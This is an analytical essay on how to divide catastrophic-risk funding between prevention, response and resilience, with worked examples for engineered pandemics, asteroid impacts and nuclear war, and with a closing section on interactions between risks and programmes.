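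Early detection has steeply diminishing returns. Snyder-Beattie expected the Nucleic Acid Observatory to be able, by the end of 2025, to detect a new pathogen before 1% of a population had caught it. *The Four Pillars* sets a target of 0.1%, at a cost of less than about $100 million a year. If infections double every three days, they take about 17 days to spread from 1% of people to half, and about 27 days from 0.1%, so meeting the target gives about ten more days of warning. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that finding a pathogen when it is ten times rarer takes about ten times as much testing. Each further ten days therefore costs about ten times as much as the last, which fits the law of logarithmic returns.

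Fast vaccines already receive much of the response money. COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year to produce, and governments and researchers now hope to cut that to 100 days. But Snyder-Beattie says the omicron variant infected about 80% of people in China within six weeks, so even a 100-day vaccine would have arrived two months too late. He wants respirators and clean buildings mainly to keep people alive until a vaccine or drug is ready.

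Refuges are a harder case because their value depends on whether the aim is to save as many people as possible or to prevent extinction. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for all their citizens, which can keep out biological and chemical threats. *The Four Pillars* treats these shelters as a small contribution because they cover only about 0.2% of the world's population. That is right if the aim is to save as many people as possible, but 0.2% is about 16 million people, and if even a small fraction of them survived and rebuilt, humanity would not die out. This supports Beckstead's point that extra shelters would add little, unless the existing ones ran out of food or people reached them too late.

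Islands could protect more people if they closed their borders in time. New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre has suggested a pandemic agreement with Australia, partly because earlier warning would let both countries respond sooner. For an island that can close its borders, earlier warning may be a better first priority than respirators.

### Why do so few people work on the later stages?

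Snyder-Beattie thinks the worst biological risks ultimately favor the defender. Many people have assumed instead that not much can stop a well-designed pathogen once it is spreading. If they are right, the later stages get little work because α is close to zero.

He agrees that the attacker has a huge cost advantage, and estimates that a national vaccine stockpile costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as the attack it guards against. But he treats whether a defender who is willing to pay can protect most people in a city as a separate question. He thinks this is possible against pathogens, though he says that for a long time no defender could do it against nuclear weapons, however much it spent.

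His reasons are mostly physical. A pathogen has to reach a person and enter the body, usually through the lungs. Walls and filters block it whatever its genes are, and because it is so small, heat, ultraviolet light and common disinfectants destroy it. A pathogen also can't plan, while the defenders can study it and choose a countermeasure. He suspects that drugs will eventually favor the defender too, since anything that copies itself has working parts that some molecule could disable, but he calls this speculative.

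The argument about barriers is stronger, and it also weakens the point about cost. An attacker who alters a pathogen may force the defender to develop a new vaccine, but the same respirators will still work. The 10,000-to-one ratio therefore applies to vaccines, not masks. Barriers can also work for long periods. Laboratories keep mice without immune systems alive with plastic, air filters and careful handling, and these mice cost only about ten times as much as ordinary ones.

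But people, unlike mice, have to go to work. Snyder-Beattie says the plan's main weakness is human error, since most of it has had little testing beyond calculations on paper. He also accepts that it could fail if a nuclear war or attacks on infrastructure coincided with the pandemic. These are good reasons to expect less from the plan than the filter ratings suggest, though they don't make the later stages hopeless.

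The neglect may also have causes that have little to do with tractability. Snyder-Beattie thinks nobody works on improvised clean buildings because the idea sounds mad. The Federation of American Scientists notes that American states began getting rid of protective equipment as their 2020 purchases expired and the reasons to pay for storage became less obvious. This suggests that the shortage of people is only weak evidence that the work is futile.

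Even so, Snyder-Beattie spends most of his budget on prevention, which he calls Plan A. He said this might change, because some of the later measures could absorb much more money and attract other philanthropists. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a biological catastrophe threatens human survival within our lifetimes at 1% to 3%. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) generally gave lower figures for catastrophe and extinction than biorisk experts did, except for natural pathogens. If the superforecasters are right, a funder might do better to work on another risk, but a lower probability doesn't by itself change how to divide the money for this one.

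### A calculation with low and high values

Suppose a group of funders has $500 million to spend on one of three measures, and the risk is spread evenly over the next ten years. The three measures don't include more vaccine research because the agencies' $6.7 billion a year would total $67 billion over that period. Another $500 million would add 0.7%, which would lower g by only about 0.2% even with α at 0.3.

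These figures come from the sources:

- *The Four Pillars* estimates that stockpiling 30 million respirators would cost less than $500 million, that essential services in the United States need between 12 million and 45 million protected workers, and that respirators last more than ten years in storage.
- It puts good early detection at less than about $100 million a year, so $500 million would pay for at least five years.
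- The experts' forecasts imply a fall of 68% in the risk of a large epidemic from DNA screening and AI safeguards together.

The values in the table are assumptions. The first and last figures for years of detection allow for a programme that costs twice or half as much as the estimate. The low figure for respirators is based on a price of $50 each, about what Wiblin paid for his.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Fall in p, low to high |
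|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DNA screening (prevention)* | | | | *5% at middle values* |
| Share of the risk from attackers who would have to buy DNA | 25% | 50% | 75% | 2.5% to 7.5% |
| Share of those attacks that screening would stop | 30% | 50% | 70% | 3% to 7% |
| Chance that the money brings in a law that would not otherwise exist | 5% | 20% | 50% | 1.3% to 12.5% |
| *Early detection (response)* | | | | *4.5% at middle values* |
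| Years of detection, out of ten | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 2.3% to 9% |
| Share of the risk from pathogens that spread unnoticed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 1.5% to 7.5% |
| Share of those outbreaks that a warning would keep from going global | 10% | 30% | 50% | 1.5% to 7.5% |
| *Respirators for essential workers (resilience)* | | | | *10.5% at middle values* |
| Share of the 30 million respirators that the money buys | 33% | 100% | 100% | 3.5% to 10.5% |
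| Share of workers who would stay protected for months | 20% | 50% | 80% | 4.2% to 16.8% |
| Fall in e if every essential worker in one large country stayed protected | 10% | 30% | 60% | 3.5% to 21% |
| Chance that nobody else would have bought them | 40% | 70% | 90% | 6% to 13.5% |

We multiply each measure's inputs to get its result. For screening, the middle values give 50% × 50% × 20%, or 5%. The last column shows the result when we change one input and leave the others at their middle values.

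At the middle values, the money should go to resilience. In four of the ten rows, a single change puts prevention first: a high chance of bringing in the law, or a low value for any of the first three inputs for respirators. No single change puts early detection first. Changing several inputs at once can shift the result much further. With every input for respirators at its low value and every input for screening at its high value, screening comes out ahead by 26% to 0.3%. With the values reversed, respirators come out ahead by 43% to 0.4%.

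Which stage ranks first depends partly on how we classify the respirator stockpile. If essential workers wore the respirators early enough to slow the outbreak, the stockpile would lower g as well as e, and we could list it under response. That would be Cotton-Barratt's original suggestion.

The table also makes screening look less cost-effective than it is, because a campaign for a law is unlikely to cost $500 million. If $50 million bought the same 20% chance of success, the funders should pay for the campaign first and spend the other $450 million on respirators. Together these would lower p by about 14%, compared with 10.5% for respirators alone. With only $50 million, they should put it all into screening. This fits Snyder-Beattie's approach of spending mostly on prevention now while looking for larger sums for the later stages.

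### What to test first

The share of workers who would stay protected for months is the easiest to test of the inputs that can change the answer. Volunteers in power stations, hospitals and water plants could wear respirators for whole shifts over several weeks while researchers measured how well the masks fitted and how often people took them off. When Snyder-Beattie gave his interview, he had not yet worn a respirator for a full working week, though his team planned to try.

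Suppose the true share is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. Without a trial, respirators lower p by 10.5% on average. A conclusive trial would let the funders switch to screening if the share turned out to be 20%, which would raise the average reduction to 10.9%. That gain would justify spending up to about $18 million on the trial.

A trial could be worth far more if it also showed how to make the masks more bearable. Raising the share from 50% to 60% would lower p by another 2.1 percentage points, as much as an extra $100 million of respirators would at the same rate. For clean buildings, *The Four Pillars* proposes a test in which randomly chosen people get two weeks to convert a building so that it cuts pathogens from outside by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

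If the masks did well in a trial, the funders might not need to buy 30 million of them. BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* proposes a two- to three-year campaign to persuade one country's government to stockpile enough good respirators to last its critical workers six months, and to replace them before they expire. The trial results would help such a campaign, and if it succeeded, the government would pay for the masks.

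## What does the rule say about asteroids and nuclear war?

For an engineered pandemic, each of the three stages had measures worth funding. With a large asteroid, almost nothing can be done at the response stage. With nuclear war, most charitable money goes to prevention, and people disagree about whether the later stages are neglected or hopeless.

### Asteroids and the missing response

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class an asteroid strike as a *large* risk because its first damage is global. Since that puts g close to 1, they recommend spending on prevention and resilience rather than on response, which would be futile. Prevention means scanning the sky and deflecting any asteroid on course to hit Earth. Dust from an impact could stop crops growing for years, so resilience means securing food.

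Elsewhere in the paper, they count advance mitigation as part of response and say it is particularly important for such risks. That seems to conflict with calling the response stage futile, unless they mean measures like food reserves, which also help at the resilience stage.

The value of g also depends on which asteroids we include. Figures in NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) imply that there are about 924 near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre and about 25,400 wider than 140 metres. According to the European Space Agency's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered*, those over a kilometre would have global effects, while those between 100 and 300 metres would cause serious regional damage. If every asteroid over 140 metres is equally likely to hit, and only those over a kilometre do global damage, g for the whole group is 3.6%.

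Nobody can do much about that 3.6% either, because it depends on the size of the asteroid. The good reason to skip the response stage is that nobody has a way to keep a large impact from becoming global, and this holds whether g is 3.6% or almost 100%. A planner who saw a low g and an empty response budget might mistake this for another case like Cotton-Barratt's pandemic.

### Have the easy discoveries gone?

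Astronomers have found 874 of the estimated 924 asteroids over a kilometre wide, or about 95%, and none of them is currently a threat. They have found a much smaller share of those over 140 metres. NASA's figures imply 45%, while its planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said about 40% in a talk that The Washington Times (2026) reported.

If each undiscovered large asteroid is equally dangerous, these discoveries cut the estimated chance of a large strike by a factor of about 18, or just over four halvings. The first halving took 462 discoveries, and the next would take only 25. The next halving would therefore cost less than the first unless each remaining asteroid is more than 18 times as expensive to find. The remaining asteroids probably are more expensive to find than the earlier ones, since ESA notes that the largest are the easiest to spot and that many of them were among the first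 found. But the proportional return may have fallen much less than you would expect from the 95% figure.

The absolute return has fallen a great deal. The first halving removed half of the original risk, and the next would remove less than 3% of it. This makes detection of large asteroids a worse investment compared with work on other risks. It doesn't make detection worse compared with asteroid deflection or food, because they too now address a much smaller risk. (NASA's count leaves out comets, which may account for a larger share of the danger that remains.)

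Most of that fall in the estimated risk also came from surveys showing that the large asteroids would miss, which didn't prevent any impacts. More searching prevents an impact only if it finds an asteroid on course to hit and people then deflect it. If it would find a share f of the remaining asteroids in time, and people could deflect one with probability d, it lowers c by the fraction f × d. Finding half of them lowers c by 40% if d is 80%, but by only 5% if d is 10%.

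### Finding asteroids and moving them

NASA spends most of its planetary defence money on finding asteroids. A 2005 law set a search target for 2020, but according to The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, the agency spent less than $4 million a year on surveys in the five years after the law passed. By about 2019, it was spending $150 million a year on planetary defence. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) puts the 2024 total at $296.7 million. Of that, $255.7 million went to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids, and $41.0 million went to everything else.

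The telescope is due to receive more money. The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* reports that Congress provided $300.0 million for 2026, and the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) lists $283.7 million in a committee bill for 2027. NASA planned for planetary defence spending to fall to $81.0 million in 2028. Because neglectedness depends partly on money that will arrive anyway, a donor should judge further spending on detection as if the telescope were already working, which makes that spending less attractive.

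The telescope could still be delayed or lose funding. NASA was still building it in October 2026 (NASA, 2026). Artvoice's *Asteroids Aren’t New — But NASA’s Budget Crisis Is* (2026) says the telescope's cost has risen from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and its launch has slipped from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. In *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, Dreier (2026) reports that the White House wants to cut NASA's science budget by 46%, though Congress rejected most of a similar cut the year before.

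The telescope's main targets are mid-sized asteroids that could destroy a city or a region. Finding them may be an excellent use of public money, but it does little to reduce the risk of extinction. A planner interested only in extinction should count only part of this spending towards R.

Deflection has had one full test, in 2022, when NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a moonlet of a larger asteroid, at 14,000 miles per hour. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit of almost 12 hours by about half an hour. But Dimorphos is only about 160 metres wide. An asteroid a kilometre wide has about 240 times the volume, so at the same density, the same impact would change its speed by about 1/240 as much.

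The earlier an asteroid is found, the smaller the push needed to deflect it. In a simple straight-line calculation, changing its speed by one centimetre per second moves it about 6,300 kilometres over 20 years, roughly the Earth's radius. With eight years' warning, the change would have to be 2.5 centimetres per second. There would have been about that much warning for asteroid 2024 YR4, which was between 40 and 90 metres wide. Its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 rose above 1% for a time in early 2025 (The Space Review, 2025).

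So detection and deflection depend on each other, and deflection lacks funding. Nancy Chabot, who led the DART mission, said, "We don't have another DART just lying around." Artvoice presents her remarks as an appeal for funding, which is a reason to check them, but Fast also said that humanity currently has no way to deflect these asteroids.

Food research gets even less. *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom*, a report for the charitable adviser Founders Pledge, lists $3.06 million in grant funding over four years from Open Philanthropy to Penn State University. The money pays for research on producing food after a large asteroid strike, a supervolcano eruption or an all-out nuclear war. That is less than $0.8 million a year, and NASA spent almost 400 times as much on planetary defence in 2024.

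Judged by spending alone, response and food look equally neglected. The rule of thumb gives a better answer when a planner also considers what the money could do, because food research is possible and there is little to fund at the response stage. Within prevention, the rule also favors deflection over more searching. The choice between searching and food depends most on d, the chance of deflecting a large asteroid in time. If further searching would find half of the remaining asteroids, and food research at the same cost would lower e by 20%, food is the better choice whenever d is below 40%.

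### Nuclear spending before and after first use

For nuclear war, c is the chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon, g is the chance that this grows into a global catastrophe, and e is the chance that the catastrophe ends in extinction. People can work on preventing first use, limiting escalation, and feeding survivors if smoke blocks the sun.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call nuclear war a *leverage* risk because a few people connected to a chain of command can cause enormous damage in very few steps. This leaves few opportunities to intervene, but blocking even one step would be highly valuable. They think response measures may be worthwhile if people can aim them at those steps, so they do not dismiss response (g) as they do for asteroids.

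*Philanthropy to the Right of Boom* takes its title from military slang for the time after an explosion. Using a database of peace and security grants, it finds that work on what happens after the first use of a nuclear weapon receives at most one-thirtieth of nuclear philanthropy. James Acton, co-director of the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy programme, said he would be surprised if the share were that high. Figures that a commenter used imply that between 2012 and 2022 about $513 million went to work on the period before first use and $17 million to work on the period after it.

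The report lists individual grants worth about $15.4 million for the later work, which we can sort by purpose.

| Purpose | Clear cases | With doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting escalation, including safer command systems | $1.0 million | $3.8 million |
| Research on the effects of nuclear war | $8.0 million | $8.0 million |
| Food and civil defence | $3.2 million | $3.7 million |

David Denkenberger, who works on food for global catastrophes, commented that much of the research on effects is motivated by prevention. If we count that research as prevention, escalation and food each received about 1/140 as much as prevention, even with the doubtful cases included. Denkenberger guessed that response and resilience might each get 1/100 as much.

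The gap may have narrowed since then, because prevention has lost money. Hear This Idea's *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War* says the field lost about half its philanthropic funding when the MacArthur Foundation wound down its programme. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* puts the remaining total at about $30 million a year. If work on the later stages kept its $1.5 million a year, the ratio would have fallen from about 30 to 19.

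Government money matters much more than philanthropy. 80,000 Hours has guessed that total spending on the problem is between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, which would make philanthropy 0.3% to 3% of it. Nobody has published a breakdown of government spending by stage, and secrecy may make one impossible. US Strategic Command plans how a nuclear war would be fought, and parts of Homeland Security also work on the aftermath, while the State and Energy departments concentrate on earlier stages.

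Suppose governments spend $4 billion a year. Earlier work gets nine times as much as later work if 10% of that goes to the later stages, and 99 times as much if 1% does. A donor who measures neglectedness by the 30-to-1 ratio is therefore ignoring most of the resources.

Acton sees government interest as a reason to fund outside work, because it is easier to change a policy that officials already care about. He also thinks military planners focus on winning and have little training in how an enemy might interpret their actions. If he is right, a small grant for independent analysis might make a much larger government budget more useful.

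Some prevention work is just as short of money, which a donor who looked only at the total for each stage would miss. Founders Pledge says that backchannel diplomacy involving the United States, in which former officials and others from rival powers talk privately, gets $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropy. That is about as much as all the later work received.

### Why do donors avoid the later stages?

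*Philanthropy to the Right of Boom* suggests several reasons why donors neglect work on limiting a nuclear war, and they have little to do with tractability. Some donors see disarmament as an end in itself, so they have no particular interest in keeping a nuclear war small. Foundations that want a reputation for promoting peace may also dislike work associated with Cold War hawks. Acton thinks the left fears that admitting that a nuclear war could be controlled would help justify new weapons, while the right fears looking like Dr. Strangelove. Researchers may not apply for grants they expect donors to refuse, so donors find nobody to fund.

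These explanations fit the pattern well because they apply much more strongly to work on limiting a nuclear war after first use than to work on preventing first use. They make the neglect weaker evidence that limiting a war is hopeless, but they don't show that it can be done.

A commenter named Stephen worried most about tractability. He wrote that if philanthropists can't affect escalation, the work is futile even when escalation isn't almost certain. Once a war has begun, leaders struggle to control escalation, and fewer people make the decisions. The reply agreed that tractability was probably the biggest problem, but still expected some easy gains because so few people had looked for them. It proposed studying how to contain a war with North Korea, how China would communicate during a nuclear war, and how escalation might work between three nuclear powers.

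The report gives another reason to fund later work, which it calls *robust diversification*. When donors don't know which strategies work, they should combine ones that would fail in different circumstances. For example, suppose two programmes each have an even chance of halving the probability at their stage. If they always succeed or fail together, p falls on average to 62.5% of its original value. If exactly one of them always succeeds, p falls to 50%. But two prevention programmes can also fail in different circumstances, so this is a reason for variety more than for funding the later stages.

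### Food without sunlight

An all-out nuclear war could set cities on fire and send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and cool the Earth. This cooling, called *nuclear winter*, could cause a famine far from any explosion. *Resilient foods* are foods that people could still produce in those conditions. The Penn State project is looking for plants that could grow in a nuclear winter and studying emergency production, health effects, and how households and markets would react.

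Denkenberger wrote that such work isn't necessarily highly cost-effective just because it is neglected, and recommended modelling its cost-effectiveness directly. Any such model needs estimates of the chance of a war, the chance that the war causes a famine, the number of people at risk and the share of them that a programme would save.

Ruhl's (2023) full report for Founders Pledge, *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, reviews estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war. Luisa Rodriguez averaged several forecasts and got 1.1% for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. Martin Hellman put the chance of nuclear war at about 1%, with a range from 0.1% to 10%.

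The table is for an invented programme that costs $100 million and stays useful for ten years. It uses Rodriguez's 0.38% with Hellman's tenfold uncertainty in each direction. The other inputs are assumptions.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Cost per life saved, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a US–Russia nuclear war | 0.038% | 0.38% | 3.8% | $4,400 to $52 |
| Chance that the war causes a global famine | 5% | 30% | 80% | $2,700 to $170 |
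| People who would starve without new foods | 0.5 billion | 2 billion | 5 billion | $1,800 to $180 |
| Share of them that the programme saves | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | $4,500 to $45 |

At the middle values, the programme saves about 224,000 lives on average, at about $450 each. The cost per life is over $1 million with every input at its low value and less than $1 with every input at its high value, so a single cost-effectiveness figure means very little without its assumptions.

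The choice between food and limiting escalation is less uncertain because both kinds of work matter only after a war has begun, so the chance of war cancels out. Suppose a US–Russia war would be all-out unless somebody limited it, and would kill 400 million people directly. At the middle values, famine adds an average of 600 million deaths. The food programme would save 1% of those people, or six million. Escalation work at the same cost would save as many if it kept 0.6% of such wars from becoming all-out.

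The figures are similar for someone who cares only about extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe one scenario in which nuclear winter kills everyone, and another in which civilisation never recovers and a later disaster causes extinction. Better food supplies would help mainly in the first scenario. If that scenario accounts for half of e and the programme would prevent 1% of those extinctions, e falls by 0.5%. To match this, escalation work would have to lower g by the same proportion.

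### How bad would nuclear winter be?

Founders Pledge calls the science of nuclear winter "shoddy". *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom* says that models predicting severe, prolonged cooling are controversial and highly politicised, and cites a series of published exchanges between Robock's team and Reisner's. Ruhl explains that nobody knows how much soot the fires would release or how much would reach the stratosphere.

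This dispute affects the choice between stages less than the food programme's effectiveness does. If the chance of famine is 5%, escalation work has to prevent 0.2% of all-out wars to match the food programme. If the chance is 80%, it has to prevent 0.8%. A more severe nuclear winter makes food more valuable, but also makes stopping the war more valuable. If the food programme saves 10% of people rather than 0.1%, the share of wars that escalation work has to prevent rises from 0.06% to 6%.

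The dispute matters much more to a donor choosing between nuclear war and another risk, because the expected number of deaths depends heavily on it. But research on the effects of nuclear war already accounts for more than half of the listed grants, so the rule of thumb gives less support for funding more of it than for funding work on escalation or food.

### Money after a war begins

Another commenter objected that past budgets make the later stages look more neglected than they are. If a full-scale nuclear war had a 0.1% chance of starting in a given year, and governments would spend $1 trillion once it began, the expected spending would be $1 billion, about 60 times what philanthropists gave to later work between 2012 and 2022.

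This calculation understates the objection. Preparations for a war's aftermath matter only if the war happens, and in that case governments would spend the whole $1 trillion. Even if each late dollar did only as much good as five cents spent in advance, late money would add the equivalent of $50 billion in advance spending. Another $10 million now would then increase the total by just 0.02%.

But money that arrives late can't buy everything. The commenter acknowledged that it may be hard to come up with good plans quickly, and researchers can't finish a ten-year crop study in a month by hiring more people. A donor to food work should therefore fund things that take a long time to prepare, such as research and tested plans. Large sums would also arrive too late to limit a war that escalates within hours, so escalation work is probably more neglected than food work.

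### Could preparing for war make it more likely?

Some people worry that leaders might take more risks if studying how to limit a nuclear war made it seem winnable, or if civil defence made it seem survivable. *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom* accepts that this concern is valid but replies that wars can also start by accident, so people still need protection if deterrence fails. It adds that civil defence might make an attack less likely, because the attacker would be less sure of its effects.

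If the food programme made leaders even slightly more likely to go to war, the harm could outweigh the benefits. At the middle values, the programme reduces the average death toll of a war by 0.6%. If it also raised the ten-year chance of war from 3.74% to 3.76%, it would save no lives on balance, and no one could measure such a small change.

How likely that is depends on the programme. A national network of bunkers might look like preparation for an attack, but research on hardy crops seems unlikely to affect a decision to launch missiles, especially since the same crops would help after a volcanic eruption. Governments can also prepare together. In the 1960s Steuart Pittman, the American official in charge of civil defence, proposed technical exchanges with the Soviet Union as a form of arms control.

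The 30-to-1 ratio is a reason to investigate work after first use, but not to expect 30 times the impact from funding it. Once we separate the stages and count late money, the case for further funding is strongest for limiting escalation, with a smaller role for food research that takes years to complete. That conclusion depends most on how many all-out wars the escalation work would prevent. If $100 million would prevent even one in 100 of those wars, it is a better investment than the food programme at the middle values, but nobody has good evidence about whether it would.

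## What if the stages are not independent?

A food programme that made leaders more willing to risk a nuclear war would lower e but raise c. Most of the calculations so far have ignored side effects like this. The formula p = c × g × e still holds when they occur, because g and e are probabilities given that the earlier stages have failed. Planners make mistakes when they change one factor and expect the other two to stay the same.

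### Pooling different risks

One way to make this mistake is to write a single product for several risks. In this invented example, risk A starts fairly often but usually dies out, while risk B rarely starts but is hard to stop.

| | c | g | e | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Risk B | 1% | 90% | 90% | 0.81% |
| Both together | 11% | 17% | 48% | 0.91% |

A programme that eliminated A would cut the summed chance of a first catastrophe from 11% to 1%, but the chance of extinction would fall only from 0.91% to 0.81%, or by 11%. Every remaining catastrophe would be of type B, so the pooled g and e would both rise to 90%. If they stayed at 17% and 48%, the chance of extinction would fall by 91%. Halving the chance that B starts would cut the pooled c only from 11% to 10.5%, but it would cut the chance of extinction by about 45%.

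A falling number of disasters is therefore weak evidence that extinction has become less likely, because most of the disasters people prevent may be like A.

The same thing can happen within what looks like one risk. Suppose amateurs and skilled groups each have a 5% chance of releasing an engineered pathogen, and 10% of the amateurs' pathogens and 50% of the skilled groups' would cause a global catastrophe. DNA screening that stopped every amateur would halve c, from 10% to 5%, but it would also raise g from 30% to 50%, because only the skilled groups would be left. The chance of a global catastrophe would fall from 3% to 2.5%, a drop of a sixth rather than a half.

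Cotton-Barratt and colleagues meant their method for "a fixed risk or basket of risks". It works for a basket if a programme lowers the same factor by the same proportion for every risk in it. Otherwise, the planner should write a separate product for each risk and weight each proportional reduction by that risk's share of the total. B accounts for 89% of the total here, so lowering any of B's three factors by 10% lowers the total by 8.9%, while doing the same for A lowers it by 1.1%. Rough shares are often enough to show which programme is better.

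### Work that pays only in combination

Some measures do little unless another measure is already in place. Suppose people can contain an outbreak only if they detect it in time, which has probability d, and their response then works, which has probability r. The chance that the outbreak goes global is

g = 1 − d × r.

| | d | r | g | Fall in g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 10% | 50% | 95% | |
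| Better response | 10% | 100% | 90% | 5% |
| Better detection | 60% | 50% | 70% | 26% |
| Both | 60% | 100% | 40% | 58% |

With detection at 10%, even a perfect response can't bring g below 90%. A donor who expected easy gains because almost nobody was working on the response might find hardly any, however good the team. With detection at 60%, making the same response perfect lowers g from 70% to 40%, a relative fall of 43%.

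If the two improvements acted independently, their falls of 5% and 26% would combine to about 30%. Together they produce a fall of 58%, so a donor who tested each one alone would undervalue the pair. Searching for asteroids and deflecting them complement each other in the same way.

To fix this, the planner should treat measures that need each other as one package and compare its cost and effect with those of work elsewhere. Within the package, the planner should compare proportional *increases* in the chance that each part works. Doubling d from 10% to 20% lowers g to 90%, exactly as doubling r does, so the money should go first to whichever is cheaper to double. However, r reaches 100% after one doubling, while d can double three times.

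Suppose each improvement in the table costs $10 million. A donor with that amount should pay for detection. The next $10 million should go to the response, where it will achieve more than the first $10 million did. It may make sense to start on the response earlier if it takes years to build, or if someone else has already promised to pay for detection.

A package whose parts must all work can remain unlikely to succeed even after a lot of work. In a conversation published by Koehler and colleagues, Cotton-Barratt gives the example of an escape that requires five ten-sided dice all to show a one. If people improved all five dice so that each succeeded on any number from one to five, escape would be 3,125 times as likely, but its probability would still be only about 3%. So before funding one part, a donor should ask how many other parts would also have to work.

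### When work at one stage changes another

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of traffic restrictions during a pandemic. These are meant to slow the disease, but they might also delay research on a treatment that would stop it from killing people. In that case the restrictions would lower g but raise e. They could also have unplanned benefits, such as making it harder for malicious groups to start another catastrophe.

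If the restrictions lower g by 20% and raise e by 10%, p is multiplied by 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, so it falls by 12%. A 25% rise in e would cancel the whole benefit. A planner can still use the rule by estimating how a programme changes all three factors and multiplying the results, instead of counting only its effect on the stage it belongs to.

The side effects hardest to estimate come from people's reactions to feeling safer. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways of dealing with a possible loss. *Self-protection* makes the loss less likely, as good wiring does with a house fire, and *self-insurance* makes it smaller, as a sprinkler does. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, they worked out how much self-protection is best for a person and how that amount changes when the person can also buy insurance.

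Whether insured people take less care depends on the terms of their insurance. Ehrlich and Yin's *The Problem of the Uninsured* (2012), quoted in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?*, explains that self-protection can be either a substitute for market insurance or a complement to it, depending on whether insurers monitor people's efforts and reward them with lower premiums. A homeowner has an extra reason to rewire the house if doing so lowers the premium.

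If extinction is the only loss we count, work at all three stages is self-protection, because it all makes that loss less likely. This includes a food reserve, which might otherwise look like self-insurance because it makes a catastrophe less deadly. Someone who only wants to avoid extinction has no reason to neglect prevention just because resilience has improved, since halving c still halves p. But governments, laboratories and military leaders have other goals, and may take more risks once a catastrophe seems survivable.

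Suppose a donor pays for refuges that halve e, and a government feels safer as a result and spends less on prevention, so c rises by 30%. The chance of extinction then falls by 35% instead of 50%. c would have to double to cancel out the refuges' benefit. A much smaller rise would cancel out the benefit of a smaller programme, as we saw with the food programme for nuclear war.

Governments don't get a lower premium for reducing the risk of human extinction, so they lack the reward that keeps insured homeowners careful. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* applies Ehrlich and Becker's distinction to whole countries, including the case where they can't buy insurance, and reports a tendency to misallocate resources. But the economists Cook and Graham pointed out that Ehrlich and Becker's theory is about things that the market values properly, and that there was no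 similar theory for irreplaceable things. People can insure a house because money will buy another one, so how they behave with house insurance is weak evidence of how governments would behave if they had better defences against extinction.

Donors can supply some of the missing reward. They could pay for a laboratory's emergency plans on condition that it keeps up its safety standards and accepts inspections, or share a stockpile of masks with countries that report outbreaks promptly. Help at a later stage then gives people a reason to keep working on an earlier one.

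### Several large catastrophes at once

Programmes can also affect one another's value through their cost. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society may be right not to avert every catastrophe, even when averting each one would be worth the cost if judged alone. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe as the largest share of consumption people would permanently give up to avert it, and the cost as the permanent consumption tax needed to pay for it.

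In one of their examples, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each would halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption. People would give up 40% to avert one of them, so either project is worthwhile on its own. But they would give up only 60% to avert both, not 80%. After averting one, they would give up at most a third of what remained to avert the other, which is less than the 35% it costs, so they do best by averting one and accepting the other.

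This happens because paying for the first project leaves people with less to spend, so paying for a second hurts more. The first project also leads them to expect a richer future, in which a further loss would hurt less.

Martin and Pindyck put the general result as "benefits add, costs multiply". They convert each benefit and cost into a change in welfare, B and K, and choose the set of projects with the highest value of

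(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s).

In another of their examples, averting the first of three catastrophes costs a third of consumption, and people would give up half of consumption to avert it. Averting either of the others costs a fifth, and people would give up 37.5%. The table gives the formula's value for different choices, and higher is better.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption given up | Score |
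|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.00 |
| Second only | 20% | 1.28 |
| First only | 33% | 1.33 |
| All three | 57% | 1.37 |
| First and second | 47% | 1.39 |
| Second and third | 36% | 1.41 |

A planner who chose the best single project and then the best addition to it would avert the first and second catastrophes and stop. Averting the second and third would have been better, but the planner would not find that combination by choosing one project at a time. The rule of thumb could miss better combinations for the same reason, since it is also a way to choose the next step.

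Which dangers society should avert depends heavily on how much people dislike large losses. Martin and Pindyck applied their method to seven dangers, using figures they describe as speculative and largely illustrative. Averting any one of the seven would be worth its cost if judged alone. When they are judged together, a moderate dislike of large losses means society should avert a very deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With a stronger dislike, it should also avert the climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms.

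A foundation with $500 million can mostly ignore this problem, because its spending is too small to make the world noticeably poorer. Martin and Pindyck agree that the ordinary test works for a few projects that are small compared with the economy, but it can fail when there are many. If each project costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%, society should carry out 17 of them under the moderate assumption and then stop, even if more are left.

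Governments planning on that scale should compare whole sets of projects. They can first discard any project that costs more than it is worth by itself, since Martin and Pindyck prove that such a project never belongs in the best set. If seven projects remain, a computer can easily check all 128 combinations. If the same policy would avert two catastrophes, as might be true of nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, governments can treat the two as one.

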